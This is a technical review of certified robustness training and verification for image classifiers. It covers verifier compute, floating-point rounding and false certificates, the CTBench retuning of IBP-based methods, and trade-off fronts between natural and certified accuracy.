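Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to train networks that take little compute to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. They argue that verification now takes so much compute that only groups with large computing resources can evaluate methods fairly, and that short time limits are already enough to distinguish the methods. In their search, they used incomplete verifiers to choose which networks to test fully.

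In the competition report, Kaulen starts from the same computational demands but concludes that the field also needs stronger verifiers, because better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees in a reasonable time. A stronger verifier can raise the certified accuracy of existing networks. It would also let new networks train with less weight on IBP, which would usually improve their natural accuracy.

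Relying only on fast bounds would substantially lower the best results at present. In the CTBench comparison, the best certified accuracy without branch and bound is 54.86%, from a network with 67.60% natural accuracy. With branch and bound it is 64.41%, from a network with 78.82% natural accuracy. The gap might shrink if researchers tuned networks for verification with fast bounds, since Mao and colleagues tuned theirs for certified accuracy with the full verifier.

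How much the verifier's speed matters depends on how the certificates are used. A certificate covers the ball around one image, so a system that needs a guarantee for each new input must run the verifier every time. For the networks on Kaulen and colleagues' fronts at 2/255, αβ-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image for those trained with MTL-IBP and 7 seconds for those trained with IBP. Both are too slow for many applications, while a single IBP check is almost as fast as the prediction itself. Certified accuracy on a test set has to be measured only once, so a slow verifier is acceptable, and its tighter result gives a better estimate of how often the network is robust on similar images.

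Papers could report certified accuracy from incomplete bounds alone and at several verifier time limits, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds. This would require almost no extra computation, because a single run at the longest limit can record when each proof finished.

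## Rounding errors and the soundness of certificates

A verifier's proof usually describes a network that computes with real numbers. The network that classifies images uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so its outputs differ slightly from those in the proof. Most verifiers also compute their own bounds in floating point. Rounding errors in the network or the verifier can lead to a false certificate, where the verifier certifies an image although an allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Researchers have found many false certificates, but nearly all involve networks or images designed to produce them.

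### How rounding can reverse a margin

Neural networks commonly use the float32 format, which stores 24 significant binary digits. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number in the format, an error of up to about one part in 17 million. Suppose that a network computes a logit margin as

margin = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5

The exact margin is 0.5, so the prediction is correct. A computer that works from left to right in float32 gets a different answer:

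1. It rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back to 16,777,216, because float32 can't represent 16,777,217.
2. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0.
3. Subtracting 0.5 gives −0.5, so the network predicts the wrong class.

If the computer cancels the two large numbers first, it gets the correct 0.5.

Ordinary logits are much smaller, and so are their errors. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring float32 numbers are about a millionth apart. But each neuron in CNN7's sixth layer adds up 32,768 products, and the order of addition depends on the software library, the processor and sometimes the number of images in a batch. Some libraries also speed up convolutions with the Winograd algorithm, which causes larger errors. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on different machines.

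### False certificates for darkened images

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that hands the problem to a commercial optimisation program. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and randomly chose 32 certified test images for each. Their attack had three steps:

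1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth makes the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find a perturbed image with nearly the lowest margin in the ball.
3. Change small patches of this image by random amounts of up to 0.0000002, keeping the changes that lower the computed margin.

They repeated this for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library:

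| Convolution method | MNIST: successes out of 32 | CIFAR-10: successes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Its first step moves every image to the edge of what the verifier can certify, so this success rate does not estimate how often certificates for ordinary test images are false.

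The looser bounds of CROWN, an incomplete verifier, gave some protection against false certificates. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard designed a small network for which CROWN issued a false certificate, and they found misclassified inputs under all five convolution methods.

### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

Someone who controls the weights can cause far larger errors. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, added a hidden switch to an MNIST network. The switch relies on the same cancellation as the example above, but with weights of 10¹⁷, because the network and the verifier both used a more precise 64-bit format. The running network cancels the large numbers first and gets 1. The optimisation program behind MIPVerify adds them in a different order and gets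 0, so the verifier treats the switch as permanently off.

Making the top left pixel brighter than 0.05 turns the switch on and moves every prediction to the next digit. At a radius of 0.1, an adversary can do this to any test image, so the true robust accuracy is zero. MIPVerify still reported the same error as for the original network, 4.38%, which corresponds to a certified accuracy of 95.62%.

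A designer could also build a switch that depends on the order in which the user's machine adds numbers. The network would then behave as certified on one machine and misclassify images on another, even if the verifier made no rounding errors.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a verifier that computes in exact arithmetic. It certifies L2 robustness from the network's Lipschitz constant. Murray added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But float32 numbers just below one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding the constant destroys much of the detail in the neurons' values. An attack then searched for false certificates among the test images:

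| Dataset | L2 radius | Added constant | False certificates found | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

These are minimum counts, since the attack may have missed some. Each network lost less than two points of natural accuracy, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

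### Ordinary networks

Murray also searched the three original networks, without the added constants, and found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, at least 70,000 times smaller than the radii in the table. At the usual radii, the attack found no false certificate for any test image.

Zombori and colleagues have similar evidence from their MNIST network without the switch. They randomly changed each weight by up to a millionth of its value, about 17 times the largest relative error of a single float32 rounding. MIPVerify's result stayed the same for every test image. When they changed the weights by up to a thousandth, the error fell from 4.38% to 4.37%, a net difference of one image in 10,000.

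A rough calculation suggests why the effect is so small. Rounding in the network can make a certificate false only if the exact worst-case margin is smaller than the rounding error. If the worst-case margins of 10,000 images were spread evenly over a range of 10, an error of 0.0001 would affect 0.1 images on average, or one image in every ten networks. That error is about a hundred times the spacing between float32 numbers at typical logit sizes. Certified training may leave more margins close to zero, but changing certified accuracy by 0.1 points would require a hundred times as many margins that close to zero.

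None of these studies found a measurable change in the certified accuracy of an ordinary benchmark network. Rounding therefore probably does not explain published differences between training methods, especially since changing the verifier, network width or schedule can shift certified accuracy by a point or more. But the evidence is limited, because none of these experiments used CNN7 or the GPU-based branch-and-bound verifiers used for most recent results. Those verifiers also introduce their own rounding errors, which the calculation leaves out.

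The risk is greater at lower precision. When Murray ran the same networks in a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009, only 16 times smaller than the usual CIFAR-10 radius. A certificate for a float32 network may not hold after the network is converted to 16 bits.

### Conflicting verdicts in competitions

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers settle contradictions between verifiers. If one tool reports a proof of a property and another submits a counterexample, the organisers run the counterexample through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the counterexample works, the proof was wrong. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one. The organisers can only catch a false proof if another tool finds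 a counterexample.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct. For example, one tool might prove robustness at a radius of 0.1 while another finds a misclassified image at 0.10001. In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed set. A counterexample whose output missed the required condition by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, but only an exact one could overturn another tool's proof. The organisers also fixed the version of ONNX Runtime and ran it on a CPU rather than a GPU. This made their decisions reproducible, although a borderline counterexample might still fail on a different system.

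None of the tools listed earlier received a penalty on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, so the organisers confirmed no exact counterexample to their proofs. This is reassuring about certificates for MTL-IBP networks, but the benchmark included only 60 images.

There is less evidence on hardware. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, write that some results in the 2025 competition changed with the hardware because of floating-point errors, but they don't say how many. Slower hardware can also cause more timeouts, but a timeout doesn't make a certificate false.

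Le and Cao also cite a benchmark on which 3% of verification tools' answers were wrong. The figure comes from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, in which Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose tools for checking C programs, not the verifiers used in certified training. They ran each tool on 912 small programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks, and had established most of the correct answers in advance. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no definite answer on the rest. Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms about safe programs. The other 10, all from one tool, were false proofs of safety, the kind of error that would inflate certified accuracy.

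Manino and colleagues translated small networks from the 2022 neural network verification competition into C and reran the counterexamples that competitors had found. For 2 of 208 properties, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version. These networks estimate probabilities or control vehicles, so the 1% rate may not apply to image classifiers. The rate also covers only failed counterexamples, not false proofs, which are harder to check because a proof has no single input to rerun.

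### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest precaution is to leave some room for error, such as by verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, or by requiring the lower bound on the margin to exceed a small threshold. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the actual error may be larger than the allowance. The precaution is still a useful check for ordinary benchmark networks. If nearly all certificates still hold with a threshold of 0.0001, rounding probably hasn't affected the ranking. For IBP and CROWN, checking this only requires saving the computed bounds, whereas branch and bound would have to run with the threshold.

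Zombori and colleagues propose making tiny random changes to the weights before verification, which disrupts the exact cancellation that their switch needs. With changes of up to a billionth of each weight, the switch permanently stopped working about half the time. When it remained active, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The defense adds almost no overhead and doesn't reduce natural accuracy, but it only works against this type of attack.

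A verifier can be made fully sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, then widening the bounds further to cover rounding in the network itself. This can greatly reduce the number of inputs it certifies. Murray tested ERAN, a public verifier that does this, on five image networks in float32. Its GPU version certified almost nothing on four of them. Even with a smaller allowance for rounding than soundness requires, it lost most of its certificates on three. Using such a verifier for a comparison could distort the results far more than the rounding errors would.

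Murray's own method needs much less computation. It keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. It certifies an image only if the margin is large enough to cover both. The method rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments and took milliseconds per image. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. The loss there was larger, but measuring the actual rounding errors by running the network at higher precision recovered most of it. So far the method handles only fully connected networks and the L2 norm, so it can't replace the verifiers used for CNN7.

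PyRAT, one of the VNN-COMP tools, offers floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. Its team ran it on a GPU machine in the 2026 competition, so its low number of proofs for MTL-IBP networks doesn't show how many proofs a tool loses by being sound.

Another option is to change the network so that rounding can't affect it. Jia and Rinard describe a network whose activations are all multiples of a step s₀ and whose weights are all multiples of s₁. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on any machine. This requires training new networks, and there is much less work on robust training for such networks than for ordinary ones.

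Checking the network's actual code would cover every detail of its arithmetic, but current tools can't handle networks of a useful size. The largest networks in Manino and colleagues' benchmark have about 170,000 parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as CNN7 on CIFAR-10. The tools failed even on most of the much smaller ones.

A sound proof may hold for one way of computing a convolution but not another, so Jia and Rinard want developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Papers on certified training could at least report the number format, library version and hardware used to verify networks and measure natural accuracy.

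## Retuning every method under one protocol

The network, the schedule and the verifier can each change certified accuracy by more than most new methods do. Ranking methods fairly therefore requires retraining them all under the same conditions and tuning the old ones as carefully as the new. CTBench (Mao et al., ICML 2025) did this for six methods. Most did better than in their original papers, and the oldest gained the most.

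### The earlier benchmark

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020; final version 2023) is a survey that includes the first large benchmark for certified robustness. It combines the group's own experiments with a leaderboard of results from other papers.

The experiments mainly compare verifiers. Li and colleagues trained seven networks for CIFAR-10, with between 50 and about 200,000 neurons, once with adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP. They then ran 17 verifiers on 100 test images at 8/255, with 60 seconds per image. Because CROWN-IBP was the only certified training method, these results can't be used to rank such methods. Also, with only 100 images, a certified accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is more than the gap between most methods.

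Complete verification has also become faster since then. On the largest network trained with CROWN-IBP, IBP certified 28 of the 100 images and the two complete verifiers certified none. Li and colleagues concluded that complete verification was too slow for large networks. Faster branch and bound now makes it practical for CNN7, and SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP depend on it. These three methods appeared after the survey's leaderboard ended in August 2022.

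Mao and colleagues call the benchmark outdated because its best certified accuracies are 89% on MNIST at 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while recent methods exceed 93% and 62%. The two low figures probably come from the benchmark's own runs, since these tested 100 images and could give only whole percentages. The survey containing the benchmark also has a leaderboard, which already listed 93.20% on MNIST and, for deterministic certificates, 60.5% on CIFAR-10. Progress since 2022 looks much smaller when measured against those results.

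### One codebase and one set of rules

CTBench implements IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP in a single codebase, where they all share the same form of training loss:

loss = (1 − w) × natural loss + w × robust loss + regularisation

The methods differ in their robust loss. Every method trains CNN7 from the same kind of starting weights, with the same optimiser, learning rate and schedule on each benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for example, each network trains for 240 epochs, including one epoch of warm-up and 120 of ramp-up. For TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues doubled the stride of the last convolution to save compute, which cuts the number of weights in the large linear layer to a quarter. Every final network goes through the same verification, ending with MN-BaB and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

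The remaining settings were open to tuning:

| Setting | Methods | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the L1 penalty | All | Six values from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, with one more for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 |
| Weight w on the robust loss | All | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 |
| Size ratio λ of the small box | SABR, STAPS | Usually the published value, raised in steps of 0.1 if many apparently robust images lacked a certificate |
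| Weight on the TAPS gradient | TAPS, STAPS | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 |
| IBP weight α | MTL-IBP | 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for MNIST at 0.1, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet; 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the other two benchmarks |

For IBP, a full grid over six L1 weights and four values of w has 24 combinations. MTL-IBP adds three values of α, for 72 combinations, and TAPS instead adds six gradient weights, for 144. Mao and colleagues narrowed the grids by judgement where they could to save compute. By their listed running times, training and certifying each of the 30 final networks a single time took about 41 days of GPU time in total.

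### Two faults in batch normalisation

While building the shared code, Mao and colleagues found two faults in how earlier implementations handled BatchNorm. For a neuron with value z, BatchNorm computes

output = γ × (z − m)/s + c

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and the network learns γ and c. When IBP passes an interval of half-width r through this layer, the half-width becomes |γ|r/s. The choice of m and s therefore changes the bounds as well as the values. The best practice is to compute both from the unperturbed images and then reuse them for the bounds.

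Some training runs save memory by splitting each batch into parts, processing them separately, and adding up their gradients before updating the weights once. This gives the same update as processing the whole batch together, unless the network uses BatchNorm. BatchNorm then computes a separate m and s for each part, and these are noisier than the full-batch values. For example, splitting 128 images into four groups of 32 doubles the random error of the mean. CTBench avoids this problem by computing the statistics from the full batch first and using them for every part. This adds little time, because one forward pass takes little time compared with a full step of certified training.

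The other fault makes the network change in the middle of a training step. Earlier code typically ran the attack and computed the robust loss with averages accumulated over past batches, but computed the natural loss with the current batch's statistics. Suppose z = 3, γ = 1 and c = 0. If the current batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the neuron outputs 1. If the accumulated mean is 0 and the accumulated standard deviation is 1, it outputs 3. The two losses then describe different networks, so a weighted sum of them isn't a sensible training target. According to Mao and colleagues, this is why earlier work had to keep w at 1. CTBench sets the statistics once per batch and uses them for the attack and both losses.

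After this fix, values of w below 1 improved both natural and certified accuracy by a large margin at small radii. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the tuned value was 0.7 for SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP. For IBP and CROWN-IBP it was 1 on every benchmark, so only the newer methods benefited from allowing lower values.

CTBench also changes BatchNorm at test time. The running averages accumulated during training lag behind the network as its weights change, so Mao and colleagues replace them with statistics for the whole population of images.

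### L1 regularisation and weight averaging

Networks trained with published settings often overfitted, doing much better on training images than on new ones. Mao and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and adjusted its strength until training and validation performance roughly matched. Smaller weights also give tighter interval bounds, which probably helps IBP.

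They tested the penalty on networks trained with IBP. The table gives certified accuracy:

| Benchmark | No penalty | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.21% | 98.22% | 98.26% | 98.13% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.56% | 93.82% | 93.66% | 93.76% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.45% | 55.99% | 55.01% | 54.11% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 34.36% | – | – | – |
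| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.04% | – | 19.82% | 19.80% | 19.82% |

The best penalty raised certified accuracy by between 0.05 and 0.78 points on four benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the weakest penalty lowered it by 0.92 points, and the search selected no penalty for any certified method. IBP already restricts the weights strongly at large radii, which may leave no room for further restriction. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. On MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy rises, falls and rises again as the penalty grows, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the gain of 0.54 points is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds.

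Mao and colleagues also used stochastic weight averaging, which averages a network's weights over several points late in training. They applied it only to methods, such as MTL-IBP, that lack a usable metric for choosing the best checkpoint. A quick IBP check can serve as that metric for an IBP-trained network, but it would be useless for the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, where IBP certifies fewer than 1% of the images. They don't report how much the averaging improves the results.

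### Published and retuned results

The table gives natural and certified accuracy for four of the six methods, with the changes in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Method | Published | CTBench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.84% / 97.95% | 98.87% / 98.26% | +0.03 / +0.31 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.83% / 97.76% | 98.94% / 98.21% | +0.11 / +0.45 |
| | SABR | 99.23% / 98.22% | 99.08% / 98.40% | −0.15 / +0.18 |
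| | MTL-IBP | 99.25% / 98.38% | 99.18% / 98.37% | −0.07 / −0.01 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.67% / 93.10% | 98.54% / 93.80% | +0.87 / +0.70 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.18% / 92.98% | 98.48% / 93.90% | +0.30 / +0.92 |
| | SABR | 98.75% / 93.40% | 98.66% / 93.68% | −0.09 / +0.28 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.80% / 93.62% | 98.74% / 93.90% | −0.06 / +0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | +0.65 / +3.14 |
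| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | −3.92 / +3.14 |
| | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | −1.38 / +0.77 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | −1.29 / +1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | −0.43 / +0.31 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 48.25% / 32.59% | +1.96 / −0.79 |
| | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% | +0.33 / +0.21 |
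| | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% | +0.93 / −0.03 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | +0.85 / +1.95 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | +2.82 / +4.21 |
| | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | +1.73 / +0.50 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | −1.59 / +1.64 |

With TAPS and STAPS included, certified accuracy rose in 26 of 30 cases. The older methods gained the most. Averaged over the five benchmarks, certified accuracy rose by 1.28 points for IBP and 1.59 for CROWN-IBP, but only by 0.39 for SABR and 0.61 for MTL-IBP. Some rankings changed as a result. On TinyImageNet, SABR's published certified accuracy was 2.53 points above CROWN-IBP's, but in CTBench it is 1.18 points below.

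Mao and colleagues write that natural accuracy also rose in most cases, though only in 16 of 30. In 12 cases, certified accuracy rose while natural accuracy fell.

### How much of the newer methods' lead remains

Mao and colleagues illustrate their main claim with MNIST at 0.3. They compare certified errors instead of accuracies. In the literature, IBP's error was 6.90% and the best method's 6.38%. In CTBench, they are 6.20% and 6.05%. IBP's excess error relative to the best method therefore shrinks:

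published: 6.90/6.38 − 1 = 8.15%

CTBench: 6.20/6.05 − 1 = 2.48%

The lead over IBP falls from 52 to 15 of the 10,000 test images. SABR and STAPS, which were ahead of IBP in the literature, are now slightly behind it. IBP and MTL-IBP both average 93.82% over three seeds.

Relative errors exaggerate small differences when the errors themselves are small, so percentage points are easier to compare across benchmarks. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP changes as follows:

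| Benchmark | Certified accuracy: published | Certified accuracy: CTBench | Natural accuracy: published | Natural accuracy: CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 13.27 | 11.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 4.41 | 5.77 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 11.64 | 9.20 |

The lead in certified accuracy almost disappears at the large radii (MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255) and on MNIST at 0.1, where every method is close to the maximum. Most of the lead remains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP's lead in natural accuracy, however, grows to 5.77 points at 8/255, so a user who wants higher natural accuracy with the same number of certificates still has good reason to prefer it to IBP.

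The drop from 10.39 to 8.42 points at 2/255 depends on an old baseline, the published IBP figure of 52.85% from 2021. By 2023, IBP on CNN7 had already reached 55.85% in the study of network width described earlier, only 0.14 points below CTBench. MTL-IBP's published lead over that result was 7.39 points, so retuning both methods slightly increased the lead, to 8.42 points.

### Separating code from tuning

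For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues got 93.18% with the published settings in their own code, compared with 93.10% in the literature, and 93.80% after tuning. Tuning therefore seems to account for nearly all of the gain. However, the 93.10% was the best of several runs, while CTBench used one fixed seed, so the effect of the code may be larger than 0.08 points. IBP training also involves no attack, so this case hardly tests the fix for BatchNorm's changing statistics.

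A second experiment used the smaller CNN5. Mao and colleagues trained it with their own code and with that of De Palma and colleagues, using the settings they had tuned for CNN7 in both. They don't name the dataset, but the figures fit MNIST at 0.3:

| Method | CTBench code: natural / certified | De Palma and colleagues' code: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.19% / 92.88% | 93.16% / 81.81% |
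| SABR | 98.41% / 92.62% | 97.33% / 90.87% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.41% / 92.49% | 98.39% / 91.45% |

The choice of code changes the ranking. IBP has the highest certified accuracy with CTBench's code but trails MTL-IBP by 9.64 points with the older code. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that their implementation is better in general. But they chose the settings using their own code, which gives it an advantage. IBP's loss of 11 points also looks more like a failed training run than the normal effect of the older code. A fairer test would tune the settings separately for each codebase and repeat the runs with several seeds.

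### How fair the protocol is

Kaulen and colleagues criticise CTBench for using a separately designed search space for each benchmark. The spaces also differ between methods. CTBench tries three values of α for MTL-IBP but mostly keeps SABR's λ at its published value, and only some methods use weight averaging. The shared learning rate and schedule may suit some methods better than others.

Several of the chosen settings are at the edge of their search range, which suggests that better values may lie outside it. On TinyImageNet, all three settings tuned for MTL-IBP are at the edge (the highest α, the highest L1 weight and the lowest w). CTBench tuned its methods more thoroughly than earlier papers did, but a wider search by Kaulen and colleagues later found an MTL-IBP network for TinyImageNet with 39.75% natural and 30.67% certified accuracy. These are 3.78 and 2.94 points higher than CTBench's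 results.

Kaulen and colleagues also object that tuning for certified accuracy often reduced natural accuracy. The effect is clearest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where five of the six methods lost 0.65 to 3.92 points of natural accuracy. De Palma and colleagues had tuned MTL-IBP for the sum of the two accuracies. By that measure, CTBench improved only IBP at this radius, and the other five did slightly worse than in their original papers.

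CTBench includes only methods based on IBP. Mao and colleagues justify this by saying that such methods have a universal advantage, but this isn't true at 8/255, where SortNet's 40.39% is about five points above CTBench's best result. Their claim to a new state of the art on MNIST at 0.3 is also too broad. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) had already reported 94.02%, slightly above the 93.95% of CTBench's best network. The benchmark supports conclusions about how six related methods compare, but only much weaker ones about certified training as a whole.

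### Errors in quoted numbers

Even a careful benchmark has to copy published results for comparison, and it can misattribute them. Mao and colleagues credit all five published CROWN-IBP results they quote to Xu and colleagues, who introduced loss fusion. Li and colleagues' leaderboard attributes three of the five to the original CROWN-IBP paper by Zhang and colleagues: 97.76% and 92.98% on MNIST, and 53.97% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The numbers are right, but a reader who follows the citation will look for these three in the wrong paper and may assume that they come from training with loss fusion.

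SABR's result on MNIST at 0.3 is easy to confuse with CROWN-IBP's. Mao and colleagues list the SABR figure published by Müller and colleagues as 93.40%, and the row directly above gives 92.98% for CROWN-IBP. A later table that gives 92.98% for SABR has therefore probably copied the wrong row. The mistake is only 0.42 points, but it moves SABR from 0.30 points above IBP's 93.10% to 0.12 points below it. It would also increase CTBench's apparent improvement on SABR from 0.28 points to 0.70.

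## Comparing accuracy trade-offs instead of single results

The main tables of Mao and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues list only one network per method and benchmark, although each method can produce many and the two groups tuned for different goals. Which network a paper lists can reverse a ranking. Suppose that two invented methods, A and B, each have three settings:

| Weight on robustness | Method A: natural / certified | Method B: natural / certified |
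|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% / 56% | 82% / 54% |
| Medium | 80% / 62% | 78% / 60% |
| High | 74% / 64% | 72% / 62% |

Method A is 2 points better than method B on both measures at every setting. But if a paper lists A at the low setting and B at the medium one, B leads by 4 points in certified accuracy. With A at medium and B at low, A leads by 8 points. A reader who sees only one row per method can't tell how much of a lead comes from the settings.

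### Pareto dominance and hypervolume

One network Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. If the two networks have natural accuracies n₁ and n₂ and certified accuracies c₁ and c₂, the first dominates the second when

n₁ ≥ n₂ and c₁ ≥ c₂, and at least one of the two is a strict inequality.

A at medium (80% / 62%) dominates B at high (72% / 62%), although their certified accuracies are equal. Neither A at low nor B at medium dominates the other. The Pareto front of a set of networks consists of those that no other in the set dominates. The front for both methods together consists of A's three networks.

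Hypervolume condenses a front into one number. With two measures, it is the area of all accuracy pairs that at least one network on the front matches or exceeds, down to a chosen reference point. If the reference point is zero on both measures, each network covers a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. For A this is

0.74 × 0.64 + (0.80 − 0.74) × 0.62 + (0.84 − 0.80) × 0.56 = 0.5332

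and for B it is 0.5040, so A leads by 6%. With a reference point of 70% natural and 50% certified accuracy, the values are 0.0152 and 0.0100, and A leads by 52%. The size of a lead in hypervolume therefore means little without the reference point. Two fronts that cross can also have the same hypervolume, even though each method is better for some users.

### Earlier trade-off curves

Before 2026, Mao and colleagues had plotted trade-off curves for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As the weight on IBP falls, natural and certified accuracy both rise at first, but beyond some point certified accuracy drops sharply while natural accuracy keeps rising. Only the settings beyond that point involve a real trade-off, because earlier settings are worse on both measures than the setting at that point.

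In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) based their whole comparison on such curves. They varied κ, the weight on the natural loss, and measured robustness by the average radius a verifier could certify. Their method, ACERT, adapts the training radius to each image. At 75% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, its average certified radius was 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for IBP training.

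They also found that IBP training with a tuned κ did about as well as SABR. But they verified every network with IBP, which misses most of the certificates that branch and bound can find for a SABR network, so the result doesn't show that the two methods perform equally well under a complete verifier.

To choose one network from a front, Nurlanov and colleagues proposed the score √(natural accuracy × average certified radius). Under this score, a 1% relative gain in one factor offsets a relative loss of about 1% in the other. A user who needs at least 80% natural accuracy would want a different rule.

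### How the 2026 search works

Kaulen and colleagues searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP automatically, with the same ranges on every benchmark:

| Setting | Methods | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | All | 0 to 5 epochs |
| Ramp-up | All | 10 epochs to 75% of training |
| Learning rate | All | 10⁻⁵ to 0.1, with up to two cuts and a choice of three optimisers |
| L1 penalty | All | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ |
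| Weight of Shi and colleagues' regularisers | All | 0 to 1 |
| Training radius | All | 1 to 2 times the test radius |
| κ at the start and end of ramp-up | IBP, CROWN-IBP | 0 to 1 |
| Final β | CROWN-IBP | 0 to 1 |
| Size ratio λ of the small box | SABR | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| IBP weight α | MTL-IBP | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Attack | SABR, MTL-IBP | 1 to 10 steps, with variable step size and a radius scaled by 1 to 3 |

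In total, the search tunes 12 settings for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP. A grid with only three values per setting would already need more than half a million networks for IBP. Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation instead, which learns from earlier trials where to look next:

1. Train ten networks with random settings.
2. Measure each network's natural accuracy, and estimate its certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. The slower verifiers run only on images that the faster ones leave open.
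3. Fit two statistical models, called Gaussian processes, to the results. They predict natural and certified accuracy for untried settings and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. Train a network with the settings that have the highest expected hypervolume improvement, add its results to the data and refit the models. Repeat this until the run has reached 100 trials.
5. Do three such runs with different random seeds and merge their fronts.
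6. If the merged front has more than five networks, group those with almost identical accuracies and keep one random network from each group.
7. Verify the remaining networks with αβ-CROWN, for up to 1,000 seconds per image, and build the final front from the results.

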